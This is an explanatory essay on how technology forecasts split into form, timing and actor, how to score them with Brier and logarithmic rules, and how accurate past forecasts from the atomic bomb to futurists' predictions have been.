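# Forecasting What a Technology Will Be, When It Will Arrive and Who Will Build It

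## What, when and who: splitting a technology forecast into parts that can be checked

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and methods people will have, and when. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, according to the National Academies' survey *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons*, a study of future military technology, for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research body that advised the Air Force, later developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see a summary of the other answers between rounds. Governments and companies now use forecasts to choose research, plan products and guess what their rivals can do.

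Most forecasts of a technology combine claims about what it will be, when it will come and who will build it. People can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, as happened with the first atomic bomb.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 while crossing a street in London. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would keep the reaction going. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* quotes his later recollection that he did not yet see how to find such an element. Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, was not discovered until six years later, according to the American Physical Society's *July 16, 1945*.

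By the summer of 1939 the element was known to be uranium. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), which Szilard helped to draft and Albert Einstein signed on 2 August, the two told President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certainly achievable "in the immediate future". They wrote that very powerful bombs were conceivable but much less certain, and gave no date for them. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, on the US Department of Energy's history site, the letter reached Roosevelt on 11 October and he set up a committee on uranium. The first bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, almost six years after the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superhuman AI, use the case in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a line promising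 a weapon ready for testing in six years would have been very valuable, but that Szilard had no way of adding it.

The letter also pointed to Germany as a possible builder. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Vannevar Bush and colleagues (1942) still told the US government that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though they admitted that such comparisons were close to pure speculation. In fact there was hardly a race. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. The historian Mark Walker, whom they dispute, thinks that the German physicists did as much as their resources allowed, but he too accepts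 that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

### Form, timing and actor

The *form* of a technology is what it does and how it does it. *Timing* is the date when a stated event happens. The *actor* is the person, firm or state that produces the outcome first or comes to dominate it. A forecaster who cannot name a specific actor can sometimes name a class of actors, such as large US laboratories.

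The National Academies' definition of technology forecasting covers whether an invention will come, when, with what characteristics and performance, and how fast it will spread. It leaves out who will make it, although the same chapter mentions a competitor's technical capabilities as something people want to predict. The omission does little harm to a buyer, who may not care which firm makes the better battery. But the question of who might build an atomic bomb was Roosevelt's main reason to read Einstein's letter in 1939.

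A technology's form includes its *function* and its *implementation*, and forecasters often get only the function right. Einstein and Szilard correctly predicted that one bomb could destroy a port and some of the land around it. They imagined a boat carrying it, because it might well be too heavy for an aircraft, but six years later aircraft dropped two atomic bombs. Better-informed people also made mistakes about implementation. The uranium committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) studied a bomb made of uranium-235, the rare light form of the metal, and judged that centrifuges and diffusion through porous barriers were both adequate for separating it. A year later, Bush and colleagues had cut the centrifuge work back to limited research. The first device to explode used plutonium, which is made in reactors, instead of uranium-235.

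A forecaster who gives a date must also specify the event it refers to. *Arrival* is the first working demonstration of a technology and *diffusion* its later spread into use, and decades can lie between them. The video telephone had arrived by 1964, when Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, showed it to the public at the New York World's Fair. Bell Labs had built a prototype by the late 1950s. AT&T launched an improved Picturephone in 1970 and, according to Invention and Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. Equipment and service cost $160 a month, according to NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II*, and sales in Chicago peaked at 453. AT&T gave up on the Picturephone in 1973.

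A judge in 1973 who treated "people will make video calls" as one indivisible claim would have marked it false. In the early years of internet calling, an article in *Invention and Technology* reached much the same verdict, arguing that most people do not want to see the person they are talking to and that video would stay a niche product. Video calling then returned in a different implementation, from different firms. In *Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct technology forecasts so seldom pay, Gwern Branwen describes watching an aunt in 2012 talk to her daughter half a continent away on FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. On Branwen's account, the old devices had not been good enough. AT&T had been wrong about the speed of diffusion, the wiring and who would profit, but right that many people would want to make video calls.

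### What happens when the parts multiply

Take a forecaster who says that solid-state batteries will work in cars at a practical price, that the first such cars will go on sale between 2030 and 2034, and that one named firm will sell them. The chance that the whole claim comes true is

P(form) × P(date given form) × P(actor given form and date).

If a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.9 to the form, 0.35 to the date and 0.25 to the firm, the product is 0.079, or about 8%. The chance that the batteries work but the date or the firm is wrong is 0.9 − 0.079, or about 82%. In those cases, anyone who grades the claim as a single sentence will mark it wrong and miss that its main part, the forecast about the batteries, was right.

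The word "given" matters in that formula because a firm's chance of being first can depend on when the cars appear. Suppose the firm is slow and thorough, with a 25% chance of being first if the cars appear in the 2030–2034 window and a 50% chance if they appear later (ignoring earlier dates). Its overall chance, given that the batteries work, is 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 41%. A forecaster who multiplies by that figure gets 13% for the whole claim, about two-thirds too much, because the firm is more likely to be first if the cars appear after the window. The same problem arose during the war. If Germany was a year ahead, as Bush and colleagues thought possible, an early bomb was more likely to be a German one, so forecasters could not estimate who would build it separately from when.

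How hard each part looks also depends on how specifically the forecaster defines it. Widening the window for the cars from five years to twenty might raise the probability from 0.35 to 0.8, and replacing the named firm with "a battery maker in East Asia" might raise the 0.25 to 0.7. The product would then be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

"Extremely powerful bombs" is a loose description and "in six years" is a precise one, so comparing them favours form and complicates any claim that timing is harder to forecast. At a horizon of one day (the horizon is the time between a forecast and the date it is about), performance was much harder to forecast than timing. On the morning of the first test, the scientists in the New Mexico desert knew the time of the explosion to within a few hours, rain permitting. OSTI's *The Trinity Test* records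 that the bomb released the energy of 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most people at the Los Alamos laboratory had predicted, and that some scientists there privately doubted it would work at all.

### From a slogan to three statements

The forecast "Video calls will replace the telephone" is true, false or impossible to decide when checked against figures for the United Kingdom, depending on what "replace" means.

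The claim is true if apps such as WhatsApp, Teams and Zoom only had to overtake the phone network. They carried 415 billion minutes of voice and video calls in 2024, against 176 billion on landlines and mobiles, according to research by the regulator Ofcom, reported in TelecomLead's *Ofcom launches review on regulation of wholesale call markets*. The claim is false if the old telephone had to disappear. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) counts 21.4 million fixed voice connections at the end of 2025 and 164 billion minutes of landline and mobile calls during that year, though the minutes had fallen by 7%. If *video* calls had to overtake phone calls, the published totals are not enough to check the claim, because the 415 billion minutes combine voice and video. Video passed the phone network in 2024 only if it made up more than 42% of the app minutes.

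The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in a conversation that the Future of Life Institute published, put first among the marks of a good prediction that it be specific, well defined and unambiguous. For the slogan, that could look like this, with a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 and with probabilities that are only illustrations:

| Part | Statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Form | In at least one calendar year from 2026 to 2040, people in the UK will spend at least twice as many minutes on video calls as on landline and mobile calls together, and internet apps will carry most of the video minutes. | 60% |
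| Timing | If so, the first such year will fall in 2026–2030, in 2031–2035 or in 2036–2040. | 20%, 35%, 45% |
| Actor | If so, and if the first such year falls in 2031–2035, Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, will carry more of that year's video minutes than any other company. | 50% |

Checking the forecasts requires phone minutes from Ofcom's yearly total and video minutes from a UK figure that counts video separately from voice. The forecaster should name the publisher of the video figure before the period begins. A call counts as video if at least one person sends a live picture for most of its length. If no suitable figure exists by the end of 2042, all three statements are void rather than false. The timing statement is also void if the form statement never comes true, and the actor statement is void if the date falls outside its window.

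The forecast uses a factor of two because video minutes may already have exceeded phone minutes, and a forecast of something that has already happened is worthless. Twice the 2024 phone total is 352 billion minutes. To reach that, video would have needed about 85% of all app minutes that year, which is unlikely. Another forecaster could fairly choose a different threshold, such as the year in which the last UK landline closes. The slogan fits both, though they are different forecasts. Because AT&T's predictions of 1970 included numbers and dates, anyone can say how far off they were.

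### Scoring the parts

Once a statement has a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true, the forecast can be scored. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. For a yes-or-no statement, its usual form today is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The battery forecaster who gave the form a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the batteries work, and 0.81 if they do not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time.

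Squaring the gap rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q. Stating a number above q to sound bold, or below q to sound careful, makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

The logarithmic score is proper too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The same forecast of 0.9 scores −ln 0.9, or 0.11, if the batteries work, and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if they do not. The two scores differ most when a forecaster says 100% and is wrong. The Brier score is then 1, which is bad but has a limited effect on an average over many forecasts, while the logarithmic score is infinite.

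For a forecast in several parts, the logarithm also turns the product of the probabilities into a sum. If the whole battery claim comes true, the joint forecast scores −ln 0.079, or 2.54, which apart from rounding is the sum of 0.11 for the form, 1.05 for the date and 1.39 for the firm. The forecaster can therefore see how much of the uncertainty lay in each part. Brier scores do not add up like this, so with them each part has to be scored separately.

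None of this works for a single date such as "2032". Almost every such forecast is false, and simply marking it false treats a miss of one year the same as a miss of thirty. A range without a probability is little better. In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee wrote that, with all possible effort, bombs might be available in quantity within three or four years. The first test came three years and eight months later, but we cannot score the forecast because the committee did not say whether it thought the range had a 50% or a 95% chance of being right.

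A forecast of when something will happen should be a distribution, which states how probable each period is. Bush and colleagues came close to giving one in December 1942. They declined to predict when production of one bomb a month could begin, but they described the chance as extremely small before June 1944, somewhat better before January 1945, and good before or during the first half of 1945. These estimates applied only if the project got the highest priority for materials and people, without which, they wrote, any prediction was impossible.

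The report's main weakness was that it expressed probabilities in words. The first bomb exploded sixteen days after the last forecast period ended, so if the explosion counts as the start of production, the third forecast narrowly failed. How badly it failed depends on what "a good chance" meant. If it meant 55%, the Brier score is 0.30 and the logarithmic score 0.80. If it meant 90%, they are 0.81 and 2.30. The report also lost information by reducing a distribution to a single estimate. Its opening summary, the part a busy reader was most likely to see, gives the best estimate as about the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. Nobody could tell from that line that the body of the report put the chance of success before January 1945 only somewhat above "extremely small".

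### Easy calls and hard calls

Many people who think about technology believe the date is the hardest part to forecast. Gwern argues that forecasts of what is possible and wanted are often right but forecasts of timing rarely are, and that someone other than the forecaster usually gets the rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls, and they consider the exact arrival date of dangerous AI a hard call.

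By an easy call, they mean predicting a result that a great many possible paths lead to, which can be done without knowing which path events will take. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk's review of their book, quotes the passage that introduces the idea with two examples. An ice cube dropped into hot water will certainly have melted ten minutes later, though nobody can compute where each molecule will be. Someone who buys a lottery ticket will almost certainly not win, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. On this view, the skill lies in finding questions about the future that have this structure.

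Questions about form, timing and actor can each include both easy and hard forecasts. The ice cube example includes an easy forecast about timing, since it sets a deadline of ten minutes. The lottery example is about an actor: it is easy to predict that any one named ticket holder will lose, but close to impossible to predict who will win. Similarly, a forecaster could be nearly sure that a particular small firm will *not* build the first solid-state car battery while having no idea who will. It is therefore more useful to ask what makes the paths converge than to treat form as easy and timing and actor as hard.

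Quirk also objects that the analogy with physics implies a confidence close to that of natural law, which the book's main predictions have not earned. The book's easy calls include some that Quirk finds hard to dispute, such as a prediction in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. They also include the extinction of humanity by superhuman AI, and Quirk is not persuaded that this is certain. One easy call on the list was wrong. Anyone would have said in 1972 that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her aircraft broke up in mid-air, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares include her case as a reason for hope. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who had given her death a probability of 99.9% would have received a penalty of 6.9 for that one event, about the same as the total for 66 correct forecasts at 90%.

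"Easy" is therefore best read as a probability that somebody should write down beforehand. Supporters of the common view weaken their case by choosing examples when they already know how things turned out. Gwern starts from a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose visions of broadband and pocket computers came true. An equally confident book whose visions came to nothing would be much less likely to find a reader today. Only a count of forecasts collected without regard to their success can correct for this selection bias.

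## How well past technology forecasts did, and on which part

Such a count is possible for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book from the Hudson Institute. In it, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a numbered list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, had helped found the institute. Because they published the list in advance, they could not have chosen the items for having come true.

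In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people from industry and universities independently grade Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable forecast that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that had not come true yet but still might, and 4 one that was wrong. A 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

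Averaging the judges' grades largely hides the difference between errors of timing and errors of form, which the grade of "not yet" could have shown. If four judges gave a forecast a 2 and four gave it a 3, it averaged 2.5 and failed, just like a forecast that all eight thought absurd. The 45% therefore measures form and deadline together. Some failures were clearly errors of form. The worst-rated forecasts included long human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Among the best were business computing and satellite broadcasts to home receivers.

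Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to long trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already under way in computing and communications in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were, which they only hinted at. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each item "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, weighed two readings. The harsher is that Kahn and Wiener expected at least 90 of the hundred items to happen. The milder is that they thought at least 90 had a great likelihood, which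 might mean as little as 65% each. Even on the milder reading, they should have expected about sixty successes.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called substantially less likely, "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%. Someone who gave each of the main list's 100 items a 90% probability and got 45 right would have an average Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50%.

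In their defence, Kahn and Wiener said that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Their list may also have been hard, but we cannot tell, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items. A hard list would excuse the number of misses better than the confidence, because Kahn and Wiener should have given hard items lower probabilities.

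### Meeting a deadline and hitting a date

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, ran a similar test on forecasts of land warfare. They took five sources from 1991 to 2000 that described the weapons of 2020, including a think-tank report and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, and reduced them to 81 statements. One statement was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, each judging only statements in their own fields. They mostly gave a 0 or a 1 but sometimes gave partial credit. A technology passed if a complete system had been tested successfully, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

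The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, the type of technology made a large difference. The 38 statements about sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times, or about once in 30 if half-right statements count as wrong. Statements about weapons fired at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. Different judges found the same pattern in forecasts made a generation apart, so it is one of the more dependable results in this literature.

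The 0.76 itself is uncertain. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, which probably raised the score. They also cut the caveats from the rest, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which may have lowered it. All the judges were Army employees, and they graded the statements at least two years before the deadline, when some of the technologies still had time to appear. The paper also gives a higher figure, 89%, for statements that pointed to a promising direction of research, but a forecast can be correct on that measure even if the technology it describes does not exist.

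Kott and Perconti told their judges to count a technology no matter which country had developed it or which army had it. A swarm of armed drones counted equally whether it belonged to an enemy or to the United States. That is reasonable for studying how technology develops, but it means the study did not test predictions of who would develop it. Albright's list could not test them either, because none of the eight best- and worst-rated forecasts names a maker.

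Both studies tested whether something had happened by a certain year, so a technology that arrived fifteen years early passed just as one that arrived on time did. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) set a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They worked for the Tauri Group, a consultancy that had analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon. They counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, and one forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016.

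Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at longer horizons. The long-range forecasts did worse even though they had wider time windows in which to come true.

Kott and Perconti point out that their 0.76 is far higher than 14%. Much of the difference may come from the scoring rule. A 1996 forecast that a weapon will be available by 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the 30% rule allows about seven years either way, from 2013 to 2027. If the weapon appeared in 2005, the forecast would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail the one Fye and colleagues used. If it appeared in 2025, the results would be reversed. Nobody has scored the same set of forecasts under both rules, so we cannot say how much of the gap the scoring rules explain.

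Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation gave the most accurate dates. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between studies that skill at predicting what will happen differs from skill at predicting when, because one team applied the same definitions throughout. The result doesn't show that experts are bad at dates in general, since people tend to use quantitative methods where good data already exist, and those cases may be easier.

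They also found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later, which suggests that making every predicted date a few years later would not improve the forecasts. But an error in years can only be calculated for events that have happened. If a predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the forecast was too early by an amount nobody can yet measure. The forecasts as a whole were therefore probably more optimistic than the measured errors suggest.

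Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, later paid for a follow-up study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 of them from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins, who had also worked on the 2013 study, could establish the outcomes of 435. Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and early and late errors were again about equally common. This time, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The two studies' findings on horizon are compatible if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off, but the change in subject matter could also explain the difference, since populations, for example, change more slowly than machines.

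Mullins scored predictions that a technology would exist differently from predictions that it would be widely used. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as correct, because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then does not. A critic and an admirer of the same futurist could therefore each choose the wording that supports their opinion.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, doubts that we can learn much from such records. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check, with a vaguer one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The old forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed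 guess, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by the study's model of such a guess, and without a good model, a success rate is weak evidence of skill.

### Half right or one in ten

The most public disagreement about the record concerns individual futurists. Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions and sorted these into three categories: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column is a recalculation that counts every ambiguous case as wrong.

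| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous cases left out | Share right, ambiguous cases counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded for Arb that the three were neither great nor terrible at prediction. Karnofsky judged their record "fine" partly because the predictions were hard. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a telephone's screen to study documents as well as to see the person they were calling. On the predictions Arb rated most difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

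Most of these predictions had no date. Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so the scores mainly reflect how well writers predicted what a technology would be. Only 25 predictions in the whole collection were difficult, clearly dated and about technology itself. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous, but the sample is too small to show much about timing.

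Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a far harsher verdict on well-known futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list and grading their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future of business, had the highest score, at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to grade. Luu blames shallow knowledge of the subjects and a habit of extending exponential curves without asking what was driving them. Dixon, for example, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

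Arb's 44% and Luu's 7% come from different forecasters and different grading methods. Kurzweil's record helps to separate the two effects because several people have graded it. An often-repeated claim puts his success rate at 86%, counting 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Volunteers later graded 105 of his predictions about 2019 on a five-step scale from true to false. Karnofsky counts "weakly true" as true and finds that false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, so about a quarter were favourable, excluding undecided grades. Luu notes that 12% of the individual grades were an outright "true", and that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average grade that rounds to "true". The same volunteers' grades can therefore give a success rate of about 25%, 12% or 3%, depending on how they are counted.

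Strict marking would lower Arb's scores as well. If we count all the ambiguous cases as wrong, the three writers' combined rate falls from 44% to 37%. Luu would also throw out some predictions Arb marked as right, such as one that people "may well" use computers to the full for creative work, which could hardly turn out false. Even so, Luu expects Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to stay well ahead of the futurists on the Wikipedia list.

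The rest of the gap probably comes from who was forecasting and what they chose to forecast. By Luu's own scoring, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, but most were about software, Yegge's own field, and looked only five to ten years ahead. Luu admits picking Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so that score cannot serve as a base rate. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. A hit rate means little unless we know how bold the predictions were, and Kurzweil's few hits in Luu's sample were mostly cautious predictions.

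Karnofsky wanted to know whether forecasts of advanced AI deserve attention, and Luu complains that Karnofsky overstates the results at each step in favor of the answer he prefers. That complaint seems fair for the Kurzweil figures. But Karnofsky's word "fine" is a defensible description of how well Asimov and Clarke predicted what technology would do, if not when.

### The famous misses

People who distrust technology forecasts cite anecdotes more often than hit rates. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, *The New York Times* suggested that a real flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*,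 and Yudkowsky, in an essay on warning signs for AI, use several such cases to argue that leading experts can deny that a technology is near until just before it arrives.

Some of these stories are weaker evidence when told in full. Rutherford was right about the experiments of the day, which used far more energy than they released, and he may also have played down the prospect on purpose. A newspaper report of his speech set Szilard thinking about how to prove him wrong, though the usual claim that he worked it out the very next morning may be wrong. The evidence that Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away is a 1908 speech in which he recalled a private remark made after a discouraging season. He went on building gliders, so he may have been venting frustration more than making a forecast. The newspaper did print its estimate, but as a joke about a rival inventor whose machine had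 just fallen into a river.

In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Less than four years after making the forecast, he was running the first reactor. Events given a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so this single case cannot show whether Fermi was a bad forecaster. The word "remote" was as poor a guide to the intended probability as "good chance" was in the wartime report on the bomb.

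The more serious objection is again selection bias, this time in favour of failures, because people chose these cases for being wrong. Suppose experts had made 10,000 public forecasts about technology. If 1% were badly wrong, a writer would have 100 embarrassing stories to choose from, and if 99% were, there would be 9,900. The writer could easily find four in either case, so we can learn almost nothing from four examples about how often experts are wrong. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, makes a related point by contrasting the measured accuracy of military forecasts with the many stories like the one about the head of IBM, who supposedly foresaw a world market for five computers.

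The anecdotes still show that an expert's confident denial does not rule a technology out, which is all one needs to know for some decisions. Rutherford's remark arguably strengthens the case for unpredictability, since he could hardly have foreseen that his own dismissal would prompt the discovery. And if aircraft and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important technologies, and both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of that group did so, however the examples were found. Rutherford's error was about form, or at least people heard it that way, whereas Wilbur Wright was working on the right machine and erred only on timing, putting its arrival 48 years too late.

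### Recent scoring with language models

Finding and grading old predictions is slow. Arb spent about eight person-weeks on its three writers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether OpenAI's o1 could do some of this work, using one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same score. Where Spicer's scores differed from Arb's, they were generally harsher, so part of the disagreement may again be about how strictly to grade. If the method works on longer texts, it could let researchers quickly grade one set of forecasts under several rules, a comparison missing from the dispute between Karnofsky and Luu.

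*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) tested language models as forecasters. It had three models rate biotechnology papers and compared the ratings with the number of patents that later cited each paper. Papers with higher ratings tended to get more patent citations, and the ratings were most useful for picking out a small group of promising papers, such as the top 1%. This tests forecasts of form, but only in the limited sense of which research will matter to inventors. Because the papers and patents already existed, the models may have learned from their training data which lines of work had succeeded.

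*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a test in which models predict research ideas and judges look for matches in later papers. One model, Qwen2.5, scored well but also made broader forecasts, and the researchers could not tell how much of its success was due to breadth rather than foresight. The results also changed with the judge. For both reasons, it is still unclear whether the models can anticipate precise, new ideas. Neither of the two studies gives a success rate for predicted dates, and neither covers which laboratory or company will do the work.

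Much other recent writing returns to older data. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) revisits a 2012 extension of the Tauri Group's work for the Pentagon and repeats that study's warning about forecasts with no date, measure or testable event. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid this problem on 1 January 2018 by publishing predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight with dates running to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), he explains that he leaves the original text unchanged and plans to mark it every New Year's Day. He marks his own work, but readers can check each verdict against the original wording, and the dates allow a test of his timing.

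### Where a forecaster can start

Past success rates give forecasters rough starting probabilities to adjust for the technology in question. Forecasts that something will exist by a deadline twenty or thirty years away have been right between 45% and 76% of the time. The rate has been 80% or more in computing, communications and sensing, and closer to half for most other things. Forecasts that something will happen around a particular year have been right about 38% of the time when that year was within ten years, and 14% when it was further away. The rates for dates already count events that never happened as misses, so multiplying them by the chance that the technology works would count that risk twice. The battery forecaster who gave the form a probability of 0.9 and the date 0.35 had a joint probability of 0.315, a little below the 38% rate for short horizons.

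These figures come from predictions that someone thought worth publishing, and nearly all were predictions that something would appear. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study does not count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. A country that relied on a list with a score of 0.76 could still face a weapon missing from it. None of these studies scored predictions of who would build a technology, so there is no starting figure for that part.

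| Study | Form | Timing | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | About 45% right by 2000; about 80% in computers and communications | Only as a deadline, mixed with form | Not scored |
| Fye and colleagues | Experts best at whether an event happens | 38–39% within the window up to ten years, 14% beyond; quantitative methods best | Not scored |
| Mullins | Records whether events happened, in several fields besides technology | No further loss of accuracy after ten years; early and late errors equally common | Not scored |
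| Kott and Perconti | 0.76 on average; 0.87 for information, 0.65 for physical effects | Only as a deadline, with no penalty for arriving early | Excluded: any country counted |
| Arb Research, as reported by Karnofsky | 32–47% right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Very little: most predictions had no date | Not scored |
| Luu | 3–10% right for the futurists who could be scored, on a strict reading | Missed dates count as failures, mixed with form | Not scored |
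| Famous misses | Experts can wrongly deny that something is possible | Errors can reach decades; no rate can be drawn from them | No evidence |
| Language-model studies of 2026 | Some ability to pick out promising research; precise foresight unproven | No success rate for dates | Not scored |

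## Forecasting the form: physical limits, demand and the number of possible routes

Starting from past success rates, a forecaster can refine the estimate for a particular technology by asking four questions about its form: whether the laws of physics permit the function, whether people would pay for it, how many separate routes lead to it, and which implementation is likely. Asking them in this order saves work, because a "no" to either of the first two makes the rest unnecessary. For example, physics rules out a perpetual-motion machine, so a forecaster need not compare designs for one.

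### What the laws of physics allow

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a case for starting with physics in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Drexler argued that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, because that would mean already knowing it. Engineering, however, aims to do things, and existing knowledge can be enough to show that something can be done. For example, when the cameras for the Voyager space probes had been designed but not yet built, scientists could use optics to calculate how good the pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but not what they would show.

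Spaceflight is another example. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket. But Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that the physics of propulsion was well understood, and that engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the main equation in 1903. It gives a rocket's gain in speed as u × ln(M/m), where u is the speed of its exhaust and M and m are its masses before and after it burns its propellant. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and burning kerosene gives an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. A single-stage rocket would therefore have to be 23 times as heavy full as empty, so propellant would make up 96% of its mass. If three stages each supply a third of the speed, each has to burn only 65% of the rocket's mass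 when that stage ignites. Engineers who did these sums could be confident that multistage rockets would reach orbit, but they could not work out from them that the first satellite would go up in 1957 or that the Soviet Union would launch it.

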